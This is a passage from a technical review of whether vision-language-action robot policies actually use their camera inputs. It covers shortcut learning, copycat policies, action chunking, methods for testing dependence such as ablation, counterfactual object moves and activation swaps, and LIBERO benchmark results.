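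A robot's own state can even determine which hand it uses. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, found that one starting pose repeatedly led a humanoid to favour its right hand for an apple on its left. Swapping the angles of just two right-arm joints between poses changed the preference. An earlier training set used two starting poses, each always paired with one apple position, so the pose alone was enough to identify the correct hand. The new set had almost the same number of recordings but used eight poses, each with the apple on the left half the time. Only the cameras could then show which hand was correct, and policies trained on this set performed much better when the pose changed.

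### Shortcuts in large, mixed datasets

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that is irrelevant to the task but coincided with the right answer in training. The feature is often in the image, as the dashboard's brake light was. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf sideways or upright, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. Against a white background, the robot often pulled sideways whether or not another book lay on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84%.

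Large datasets can have the same flaw. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three of these policies went for a coke can instead. The spoon and coke tasks came from different parts of the collection, which look so different that the likely tasks can be predicted from the scene.

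For two parts with no camera view or task in common, Xing and colleagues derive the strength of the link between view and task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the sum of the entropies of the views and tasks within both parts. With one view and one task in each part, C is zero and the task can be identified from the view alone. With four views and four tasks in each part, all equally common, C is 8 bits and the link between view and task falls to a third.

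More variety in the training data helps only if factors such as viewpoint and task vary independently. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. In a test with a real robot arm, π0 learned two tasks, each from a different camera view. It then tended to perform the task that matched the view, whatever the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both views, raised success on new combinations from 20% to 75%.

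### Causal confusion and the copied action

The network that braked when the dashboard's brake light came on had learned to rely on a signal that the driver's own braking produced. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this causal confusion in the video game Pong by showing the player's previous action as a symbol in a corner of the screen. The policy trained with the symbol was better at predicting demonstrations it had not been trained on than a policy trained without it, but it played worse. They also cite a simulated driving study in which giving the model the car's past path helped it match recorded driving but nearly doubled collisions.

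*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of causal confusion the copycat problem, in which the policy repeats its previous action because that usually matches the demonstration. If a driver changes what they are doing at one recorded moment in a hundred, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 99% of the time, but it may be wrong when a pedestrian appears. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a copycat car that brakes late or not at all, despite low loss on both training and validation data.

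Withholding past actions from the policy does not solve the problem, because policies commonly learn to infer them from successive images, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021). Such a policy uses its camera mainly to infer its own recent actions. It would still fail if someone covered the lens, so in that test it would appear to respond to its surroundings.

### What pretraining adds

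A VLA also brings expectations from the text and images on which developers trained its underlying model, such as where mugs usually stand or which way a door opens. Bayes' rule shows how a learned prior of this kind should combine with an image:

π(a | o, s, l) = p(a | s, l) × p(o | a, s, l) / p(o | s, l)

The first factor is the prior, and the fraction measures how strongly the image favours that action. Suppose an image favours a cup at 60 centimetres over one at 40 centimetres by a hundred to one. If the prior gives 40 centimetres a 90% chance, 60 centimetres still becomes about 92% probable. If the prior gives 40 centimetres a 99.99% chance, 60 centimetres reaches only about 1%. An overconfident Kalman filter discounts its measurements for a similar reason.

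Pretraining can also lead a policy to neglect one camera in favour of another. *MaskVLA* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenVLA-OFT, a model pretrained with a single camera view and then adapted to robots with additional wrist cameras. Heat maps of its visual processing showed that it focused on the main camera's view, including logos on the robot's arm, and largely ignored the wrist views. This evidence is indirect, because heat maps do not show how the robot's action would change if a wrist view changed.

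### Do more data and larger models remove the problem?

More training data does not reliably stop a controller from disregarding its sensors. Park and Levine gave some of their policies the last 25 readings instead of only the latest. These policies fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse than those given only the latest reading, even with unlimited fresh data. The policies received object positions as numbers, so poor vision cannot explain the result. Park and Levine leave open whether the policies copied past actions or encountered unfamiliar histories more often.

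In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) favour the explanation that training data covers too few of the histories a robot may encounter. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations by skilled operators contain few of the mistakes a robot will make. In one simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password and remember how many buttons it had pressed. Training the network to also report that number improved its accuracy on expert recordings but cut the robot's success rate from 56% to 19%.

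The best evidence that data can help comes from *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). On a simulated furniture task with 1,000 demonstrations, policies that received 12 to 20 past images reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that received two. However, the researchers also randomly withheld the features of the most recent images during training to keep the policy from relying on them alone, so data may not be the only cause of the improvement.

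In one case, more data cannot help. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider a small module that learns from a human operator's interventions to correct a large policy. The module is trained to predict the human's action minus the policy's. They prove that if the module also receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel the policy's part by copying it, so its task becomes equivalent to learning the human's whole action from scratch and the large policy's skill is wasted. They call causal confusion in general "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

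Larger models help somewhat. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, attached the same action-producing network to pretrained models of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. The largest scored 87.8% on LIBERO Goal after 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion model scored 85.6% after 50. On LIBERO-PRO, which alters the surroundings and objects, the largest scored 45.1% and none of the others exceeded 31.3%. But the largest had scored 96.1% on the unaltered tasks, and a larger model was not always better. One 32-billion model scored 22.8% on the altered tasks, while a 2-billion model from the same family scored 29.3%. The failures on altered tasks could come from misreading the scenes or from ignoring them.

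### Acting between readings

A policy that uses every image it receives can still act without sensor feedback for part of the time. Most current robot policies produce a sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy takes new readings. *π0* (2024) reports that the model's faster robots carry out 25 actions between readings, which takes half a second, and that its slower arms go 0.8 seconds between readings. If someone moves a cup just after a reading, a hand reaching for it at half a metre per second can travel 25 centimetres in half a second before it responds. A test that moves the cup before the arm starts would not reveal this delay, because the first image would already show the new position.

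Slow computation is only part of the reason for chunks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) cites at least 321 milliseconds per decision for a version of OpenVLA optimised for speed, but π0 needs only 73, so it could take new readings several times in half a second. Robots often perform better when they take new readings less often. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human demonstrations used for training. People pause and follow plans that a policy cannot infer from only one or two images, so a policy that decides afresh at every step may switch between plans or repeat a movement endlessly. A chunk commits it to one plan for a while. When the researchers replaced the human demonstrator with a program that acted only on what the policy could see, policies did best when they took new readings at every step or close to it.

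Park and Levine similarly found that a policy that chose each action from the latest reading almost always failed. A policy that received readings up to nine steps old did well, though not as well as one that used chunks. Imitation can therefore reward acting on old information.

Later actions in a chunk drift away from what the policy would choose with current readings. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) measures reactivity by comparing each action the robot carries out with the first action of a new chunk computed at that moment. Shortening the chunks may not fix this. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, introduced small errors into a robot's movements and found that computing a new chunk did not consistently shrink those errors.

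A policy with a longer memory can benefit from reading its sensors more often. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and slipping paper into a small bag, Zeng and colleagues found that policies given two images did best when they carried out eight actions between readings, while policies given eight images did best with two actions between readings and succeeded more often. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that a policy can also learn from long chunks of actions without carrying them out in full. In the password task, a policy trained to predict 50 actions but stopped after 10 did much better than one trained to predict only 10. The longer prediction makes the policy less likely to copy its previous action, perhaps because that action is little help in predicting what the robot should do 50 steps later.

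## How can a test show that an action depends on a sensor?

The most direct way to show that an action depends on a sensor is an intervention, as in the trial with the moved cup. Researchers also use weaker methods, mostly because those take fewer resources. The table lists the methods from weakest evidence to strongest.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
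| Attention map | The network gave weight to the image | The information may have travelled by another route |
| Blind baseline | If the sighted policy does much better, it uses the sensor somewhere | The sighted policy may still use the sensor |
| Blanking or noise | The input affects the policy, perhaps only by confusing it | The actions may have changed without changing the score |
| Images from another episode | The content of the images matters | The images may matter in other situations |
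| One fact changed in the scene | The action depends on that fact | The policy may have misread the change or ignored it |
| Activations swapped between runs | That part of the network carries information that steers the action | Another part may carry it too, or make up for the change |

### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight a network gives to each piece of its input while it computes an output. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in a driving model that writes its reasoning and then a path. In its final layer, the model gave 11.5% of its attention to the camera images while writing the reasoning, but only 1.8% while writing the path. Another 27% went to text that stated the car's speed, past positions and route.

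A low share of attention on the camera images does not prove that the model plans without them, because the network may already have copied the information it needs out of the images. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) found that this happens in MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model for robot arms. By the middle layers, the target's location had moved into the network's representation of the prompt, including words such as "the". An attention map of those layers could show the model attending to text while it was using information from the cameras.

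High attention to a sensor's input doesn't prove that the action depends on it either. In the swapped-object test on π0.5, attention followed the object to its new place, but the arm usually went to the old place. *PARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls attention "a diagnostic rather than proof" of dependence.

Blocking a model's attention to an input is a stronger test than viewing that attention. When *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocked π0.5's attention to the image during action generation, performance on simulated tasks fell by 95.9 points. Blocking attention to the instruction lowered performance by only 1.3 points, so the large drop was not merely an effect of blocking attention. The small drop does not show that π0.5 ignores instructions, because the parts of the network that process the image can also take in the instruction, which may still have influenced the action through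 them.

### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a policy trained without the sensor. Song and colleagues trained one driving model with camera images and written reasoning, and another with neither. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving, the sighted model scored 92.4 in closed-loop tests and the blind one scored 92.5. A model with images and reasoning but without the text about speed, past positions and route scored 79.2.

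This is mainly a finding about the benchmark. If a blind model can reach a given score, the same score from a sighted model does not show that the sighted model uses its images. The sighted model is a separate network, however, and may have learned to use images even if it did not need them to reach that score.

A blind baseline is more informative when it fails. If the two policies differ only in the sensor and the sighted one does far better, it must be using the sensor for something. The policies trained without instructions gave this kind of evidence on LIBERO Goal, where they mostly failed and ordinary policies mostly succeeded. Testers can therefore use a blind baseline to choose scenes, dropping those it can solve.

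### Blanking the image, and the relative dependency measure

Ablation tests the policy itself by blanking or removing an input after training. He and colleagues summarise the effect with a relative dependency measure:

D = (perturbed score − clean score) / |clean score|

In their simulated crash tests, replacing the camera image with random noise lowered a driving model's safety score from 1.555 to 1.471. That gives D = −0.084 / 1.555, or −5.4%. Leaving out the image gave −14.6%. Neither condition gave the model any information about the road, so lost information cannot explain the gap between the two results. Unless the gap is due to chance, part of D must reflect how the network responds to an unusual input. As with the camera view removed from π0.5, a lower score may therefore result from the unusual input and not show that the model uses the camera.

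D also depends on how the tester expresses the score. Suppose blanking a camera lowers an arm's success rate from 97% to 95%. D is −2% when calculated from the success rate but +67% when calculated from the failure rate, which rises from 3% to 5% in the same trials.

A policy may use the image even if its score improves when the image is scrambled. When He and colleagues shuffled large blocks of the encoded image, the safety score rose by 8.0%. They suggest that the scrambled image made the model drive more cautiously. If so, the image did affect the driving, but a tester who looked only for a drop in the score would miss it.

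A score can stay level while the actions change. In the trials with noise, the car collided in 73.7% of runs, down from 76.6%, but left the road in 5.4%, up from 1.5%. These changes partly cancel out in the overall score. A car that switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right may even get the same score.

Comparing the actions themselves avoids this problem. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, measure how much the image raises the probability that the model gives to the correct decision:

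contribution = log p(decision | image) − log p(decision | black image)

If a black image lowers the probability of the correct decision from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will still usually choose it, and a score based on the model's top choice will not change. The contribution of 0.41 does show the change. But a black image is a strange input, so confusion could also explain the result.

### Images from another episode

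Testers can avoid strange inputs by showing the policy ordinary images from a different episode. When Song and colleagues replaced their driving model's images with those of a contradictory scene, its closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.3. When they instead cropped the correct images and added noise, the score fell to 90.8. We would expect these results from a model that is sensitive to the quality of its images but makes little use of their content.

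The null result is persuasive because the false images should have caused a model that relied on the camera to make mistakes. But it applies only to the driving in that benchmark, much of which can be predicted from the car's recent motion. A larger drop would have shown that the content of the images mattered, but not which part, because the test changed the whole image.

The borrowed images may also conflict with the machine's state. A camera might show the gripper above the table while the joint angles place it inside a drawer, a combination absent from the policy's training data. Testers can remove most of this conflict by pairing episodes that start from the same pose and comparing only the first action.

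### Moving the target and measuring the response

Moving the cup a robot is reaching for is a counterfactual test because it changes only one relevant fact. If the robot's reach does not follow the cup, the policy may have misinterpreted the image or not used it, and the test does not show which.

The result of a test also depends on when the tester changes the input. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT in simulation and found that each input's contribution varied between phases of a task. The robot could also compensate later for information it had lacked earlier, without returning to its original path. A tester who recorded only final success could therefore wrongly conclude that the early images had no effect.

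Measuring the movement itself is therefore better. Suppose a tester runs 50 pairs of trials. The two trials in a pair are identical, except that in one the target is 10 centimetres further to the right. For each pair, the tester records how far to the right the gripper's closing point shifts, counting a shift to the left as negative.

response ratio = shift of the reach / shift of the target

A policy that follows the target fully has a ratio of 1, and one that ignores it has a ratio of 0. A mean shift of 2 centimetres gives 0.2, but very different policies can produce that mean:

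| Shifts in the 50 pairs | Mean shift | Standard deviation | Reaches within 3 cm of the moved target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 reaches shift 2 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm | 0 |
| 10 reaches shift 10 cm, 40 do not shift | 2 cm | 4 cm | 10 |
| 30 reaches shift 10 cm right, 20 shift 10 cm left | 2 cm | about 10 cm | 30 |

A policy whose reaches all shift 2 centimetres behaves like a Kalman filter with a low gain. It combines the image with a strong prior estimate of the target's position, and it misses every time. A policy that responds fully in ten pairs and not at all in forty can clearly use its camera, so the engineer should look for what those ten pairs have in common, such as the lighting or the type of object. If the reach shifts 10 centimetres in every trial but goes the wrong way in 20 of them, the policy depends on the image every time but often misreads it.

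The tester therefore needs to report all 50 shifts, for example in a histogram, as well as the mean. Fifty pairs are enough to tell these patterns apart, but not to certify a robot. In the swapped-object test, π0.5 occasionally reached the moved object and otherwise usually went to the old place. This looks more like occasional full responses than a weak response every time.

Three more sets of trials help interpret the results. Repeating trials with the target in its old place and fresh random noise shows how much the reach varies when the target has not moved. Replacing the tablecloth, which should not shift the reach, checks whether the policy reacts to any visible change. Moving the target by 2, 5, 10 and 20 centimetres can show whether the policy follows small shifts but reverts to its usual reach after larger ones.

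Song and colleagues used a similar ratio to test how strongly a driving model depends on the car's reported motion. They left the camera images unchanged and added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed. A ratio of 1 would mean that the end of the planned path moved as far as the false speed would have carried the car. The average was 2.17, so the model overreacted to a speed that didn't match the images. Random variation in the plans would also raise this ratio, because it counts distance moved in any direction. The signed shift in the cup example avoids this problem.

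### Swapping activations between two runs

If the reach doesn't follow a moved object, the network may have lost the information about which object to pick up or where that object is. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* distinguishes these possibilities in three VLAs (π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot) by copying activations, the numbers a network computes internally, from one run into another.

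Suppose an apple stands on the left, a banana stands on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The researchers run the model on this scene, but replace some of its activations with those from a second run, in which the layout, the requested object or both are different. The copied activations might carry the layout, the identity of the requested object, or the location of the target. Each possibility predicts a different pattern of reaches:

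| Second run | If the copy carries the layout | If it carries the requested object | If it carries the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, banana requested | Right | Right | Left |
| Same layout, banana requested | Left | Right | Right |
| Objects swapped, apple requested | Right | Left | Right |

In the top row, for example, the banana is now on the left in the second run. If the copied activations carry only "banana", the arm should reach right, where the banana is in the original scene. If they carry only "left", the reach should not change.

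The researchers used 13 pairs of household objects. For each of the three comparisons, they tested 26 pairs of inputs in both directions, making 52 ordered pairs per comparison and 156 in all. They measured the effect as a fraction E, which is 0 if the copy does not move the planned path towards the other object, and 1 if it moves it all the way to the path the model plans when asked for that object.

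In the early layers, the image activations carried the layout of the objects. Whenever the layouts differed, copying these activations for the more influential camera moved the arm's path almost all the way to the other object. The early activations at the object's name determined which object the arm moved toward. In deeper layers, the network combined the layout and the object's name into a target location, which it stored in the activations for the prompt's text and, in π0.5, also in the part that processes the image.

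The module that produces the movements reads this information mainly from one to three adjacent layers. When the researchers copied three adjacent layers there between runs with different target locations, the path moved at most about 40% of the way in MolmoAct2 and about 70% in the other two models. When the objects and the request both changed in a way that kept the target on the left, E never exceeded 0.022 in either direction.

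That null result could also have occurred if the copied layers carried the new layout and the new request separately, and the movement module combined them and produced "left" again. To test this, the researchers copied the image, the object's name and the text separately at those layers. The effect stayed at or below 0.05, compared with 0.42 to 0.88 when the target's location differed. This supports the conclusion that the layers mainly pass on a location.

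A test must cover each camera, because models differ in which camera influences them more. In the same study, the wrist camera had more influence on π0.5 and MolmoBot, and the external camera had more influence on MolmoAct2. A tester who altered only the external camera's images could underestimate how much π0.5 uses its cameras.

All these swaps took place at the first moment of an episode, with two possible locations, so they do not show how the models guide a grasp. Some indirect evidence suggests that the same layers matter later. A version of MolmoBot whose movement module read only three of the 36 layers succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original.

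Unlike the response ratio, E does not measure whether the model's normal response is large enough, because it only compares the effect of the swap with that response. If a model shifts its reach by only 2 centimetres when the target moves 10 centimetres, a swap that reproduces those 2 centimetres gives E = 1. An activation swap can show how information travels through the network, but the tester still needs to move real or simulated objects to find out whether the robot responds enough.

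Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found more reasons to be careful with activation swaps when they used them to study the role of instructions in π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Their results show that language influences the action, but not that the models understand it. In GR00T, naming an object that was not in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right one. They also tried a faster method that estimates the effect of a swap from gradients. Its estimates closely matched the effects of real swaps in GR00T (correlation 0.95) but not in π0.5 (0.09). Some effects in the last layers had the opposite sign from the one expected, perhaps because later parts of the network compensate for a disturbance. Such compensation could also hide the importance of a part that the model normally uses.

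### Is written reasoning evidence of what a model sensed?

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they act, for example that a traffic light is red and the car should stop. This text is good evidence of sensing only if it changes when the scene changes. It explains the action only if the action would have been different without the text.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues point out that plans, object lists and descriptions of the next step are often predictable from the image and instruction that the model already has. The information limit from the previous section applies here too, with r for the written reasoning:

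I(a; r | o, l) ≤ H(r | o, l)

If the image and instruction determine the text, training does little to make the model use that text. In a familiar scene, the instruction alone may be enough to predict the text. For example, a model that has always seen the cup on the table could write "reach for the cup on the table" even with its camera covered.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, inserted hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 driving images. The written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 responded appropriately in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both responded, with the reasoning explaining the path, in only 4.6%. So even when the path responded, the reasoning usually did not explain why. A model that the researchers had trained for consistent reasoning reached 7.6%, a difference of about two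 scenes, which is too few to show a reliable improvement. An image generator drew the hazards, and none of the models had seen such images in training.

Other tests edit a model's reasoning and check whether its action changes, and the results differ sharply between models. Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in their model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. They also mirrored the car's recorded past path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model's reasoning still matched the scene, but its planned path followed the false history. By contrast, when Lin and colleagues replaced their own model's reasoning with an incorrect version, its navigation score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.1% to 11.8%.

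Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found that correcting a VLA's reasoning improved one model's actions but had little effect on another's. They trained a separate model to detect when the reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards a correct version. For Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% and cut collisions by 30.4% on a difficult set of simulated drives. For the robot-arm model DeepThinkVLA, it raised the accuracy of statements about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success hardly changed.

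When a model depends strongly on the text, a mistake in the text can override a clear image. Lin and colleagues also trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards. These models performed better and relied more on the image. However, an explanation written after the model chooses an action cannot have caused that action, so these models' explanations reveal less about how they made the choice.

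A match between reasoning and action is therefore weak evidence. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose actions follow from its reasoning will pass their consistency checks, but that a model can also pass them while computing its actions another way. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that a robot-arm model's written plans were always correct on familiar tasks, and that most of its failures came from actions that did not carry out the plan. They reduced the mismatch by simulating several action sequences and choosing the one whose outcome best fitted the plan. This makes the action agree with the plan, but it does not check whether the plan is correct for the scene.

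Training can strengthen the link between text and action. Puthumanaillam and colleagues propose ARC, a method in which the model learns from text that explains why each action is appropriate and what it should achieve. At first, π0.5's actions changed little when the researchers gave it reasoning that contradicted the demonstrated action. They then made about 5% of the training texts contradictory and penalised the model for staying close to the demonstration in those cases. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, whose language component is four times as large as π0.5's, responded to contradictory text without this penalty.

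ARC raised π0.5's success rate on a set of real tasks by 82.2 percentage points. But during operation, a separate vision-language model generates the reasoning from the camera images. The text is therefore evidence of what that model detected, and a tester would still have to change the scene to find out what information π0.5 uses from its own cameras.

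## Do robot arms run by foundation models use their cameras?

Robot arms run by foundation models do use their cameras. Nearly all the models tested fail when the images turn black or show a different scene. But many seem to use the images mainly to recognise a familiar scene and to guide the hand once it is close to something. Otherwise, they seem to move the hand to where it went in training. Reacting to an image, locating the requested object in it and checking that the object is there are separate abilities. Most of the evidence comes from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, whose standard test a model can pass without being able to locate a moved object or notice a missing one.

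### A benchmark that memorised movements can pass

LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each. In Object, the arm picks up a named item of food, and in Spatial it picks up a black bowl from various places. The ten tasks in Goal all share one scene, and those in Long mostly combine two steps. Developers train a model on demonstrations of these tasks and test it on the same tasks, usually from 50 starting arrangements per task. Zhou and colleagues point out that the tests use the same instructions, surroundings, objects and conditions for success as training, apart from the tiny shifts in position mentioned earlier. A model that has memorised one movement per task can therefore score close to 100%.

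Their benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, changes one of these things at a time. Besides removing the bottle of salad dressing, as described earlier, they put alphabet soup in its place, and the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before and picked up the dressing. These are individual demonstrations, but the success rates for LIBERO Goal on the *LIBERO PRO Webpage* show a similar pattern:

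| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Object's colour, texture or size | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Instruction reworded | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Surroundings | 98% | 39% | 46% |
| Objects' positions | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Different task requested | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models perform well when an object is repainted or an instruction is reworded, changes that call for almost the same movement as before. They perform worst when the objects move or the task changes, because the old movement is then wrong.

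Later results qualify the scores of zero. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed as well as whether the task succeeded. With the objects moved in LIBERO Goal, OpenVLA-OFT never completed a task, but it went to the right object first in 29.6% of attempts. π0-FAST, a variant of π0, did so in 48.6% of attempts and completed the task in 4.6%. An arm can therefore score zero even if it often finds the right object and only fails afterwards. In a corrected evaluation, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also gives π0.5 a score of 21.2% when a different task is requested in LIBERO Goal, where the original table has zero.

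Some of the altered scenes are impossible for any policy. *RageVLA* (2026) repeated LIBERO-PRO's tests with objects moved by increasing distances. It counts an episode as infeasible if the object starts beyond the arm's reach or the basket is off the table. The paper's own model, trained on artificially varied data, succeeded in 94% to 96.5% of attempts when objects in LIBERO Object swapped places. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 16.6%. So the collapse can be avoided, though it is common among published models.

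### Changes that should make no difference

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of them:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Instruction rewritten | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
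| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Layout of objects | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

The drop in success after a change of viewpoint is good evidence that these models use their images. Moving the camera changes nothing on the table, so an arm that replayed a memorised movement without using the image would succeed as often as before. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8%, so its actions must depend on the image, though they work from only a narrow range of viewpoints. The results for a new starting pose are more consistent with memorisation, because a memorised series of small movements ends in the wrong place if it starts in the wrong place.

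The layout scores combine trials in which Fei and colleagues added stray objects with trials in which they moved the target. Several models did only slightly worse with stray objects but much worse when the target moved. This mixture may partly explain why π0.5 succeeds in 85.8% of LIBERO-Plus layout trials, according to Zhang and colleagues, but in only 16.6% of the LIBERO-PRO trials where the target swaps places with another object.

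Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus, but their weak points differ. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites averages of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt, although VLANeXt's developers used scores on this benchmark to help choose its design. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% across the 10,030 altered versions, and did worst with new starting poses (60.77%) and viewpoints (65.67%). The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 96.2% with new starting poses but only 60.9% with new viewpoints and 58.4% with new layouts.

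A flaw in the benchmark may affect all these numbers. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that most LIBERO-Plus instructions end with stray text giving the settings of the change. Some failures that seem to be caused by a new viewpoint or a rewritten instruction may therefore be caused by that text.

### What happens when the images are missing or wrong

When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black one, the success rate fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the fixed camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. Black images could lower success partly by confusing the models, so ordinary images from another episode make a better test.

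Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models*, ran that test on Fast-WAM, a model that learns to predict video as well as actions. They replaced the live images with a recording from an unrelated episode, which kept playing as the arm moved. In a separate test they left the images alone and gave the model an instruction from another task. They used LIBERO and RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots:

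| Input to Fast-WAM | RoboTwin, standard scenes | RoboTwin, randomised scenes | LIBERO, all suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.2% | 91.9% | 96.6% |
| Instruction from another task | 31.3% | 25.1% | 30.4% |
| Images from another episode | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0% |

The tests with altered inputs ran 20 episodes per task on RoboTwin, or 1,000 in each kind of scene, and 800 episodes on LIBERO. Success always means completing the original task, so a model that obeyed the wrong instruction would score close to zero. The 25% to 31% therefore measures how often the robot did what the scene suggested instead of what the instruction said.

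Zhan and colleagues warn against concluding that the model does not use language, since the wrong instruction cut success by about two thirds. They add that the tests differ in size and structure. The borrowed images also conflicted with the robot's live readings of its own state, which may have caused some of the drop in success. But another trial supports the view that Fast-WAM depends on its cameras and needs new images as it moves. When the researchers showed it the correct first image throughout the episode, success on RoboTwin was also close to zero, although that image accurately showed where everything was at the start.

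Blocking attention inside the network gives a similar result for π0.5. *VLA-Trace* found that π0.5 fails almost completely when the action-generating part of the model cannot access the images. OpenVLA kept some of its ability under the same block, from 1.0% in Long to 44.0% in Spatial, but failed completely when it could not access the text of its prompt while choosing actions. OpenVLA may still rely on the images just as much, because information from them may already have moved into the network's representation of the text, as it does in MolmoAct2.

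### Recognising a scene is easier than following an instruction

An arm can depend heavily on its camera and still use it only to work out which familiar scene it is in. The simplest test is to remove the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, did this with three models that normally succeed in 94% to 97% of attempts:

| Success without an instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
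|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

Each task in LIBERO Object asks for a different item. If OpenVLA-OFT gets the right one 98% of the time without an instruction, it is almost certainly identifying the task from the image. It can't do this in LIBERO Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene.

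*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares the influence of images and instructions across several architectures, and its conclusion changed as the study grew. The abstract of an earlier version, based on more than 25,000 episodes with three models, reported that vision "completely dominates language" and that a blank instruction did no measurable harm. The current version covers six models and more than 420,000 episodes, and in these tests a blank instruction reduces π0.5's success from about 90% to between 5.8% and 56.6%, depending on the suite. Vision still has more influence than language in four of the five models that take instructions, when the scene alone reveals the task. π0.5 also seems little affected by the meaning of some instructions. When told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

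Fang and colleagues tested what arms do when the instruction differs from the task usually paired with the scene. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that keep LIBERO's layouts but change the instruction to something else the arm could do there. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of attempts and the object from the familiar task in 65.6%. OpenVLA-OFT did so in 4.7% and 83.6%, respectively.

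When the researchers removed the familiar object from some of these scenes and gave the same instructions, the three models' average rate of contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and their average success rate rose from 20% to 40%. This suggests that the sight of the familiar object had been drawing the arm towards it. A policy that replayed a movement without using camera images would not be expected to improve, so these arms were using their cameras even when they reached for the wrong object.

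### Why a model that locates an object may still reach for its old place

If an object has been moved and the arm still reaches for its old place, the arm may be following the scene or the instruction. Suppose the soup was always on the left in training, and someone swaps it with the milk on the right. If the arm is told to fetch the soup and goes left, it may always go left in this scene, or it may have learned that "soup" means left.

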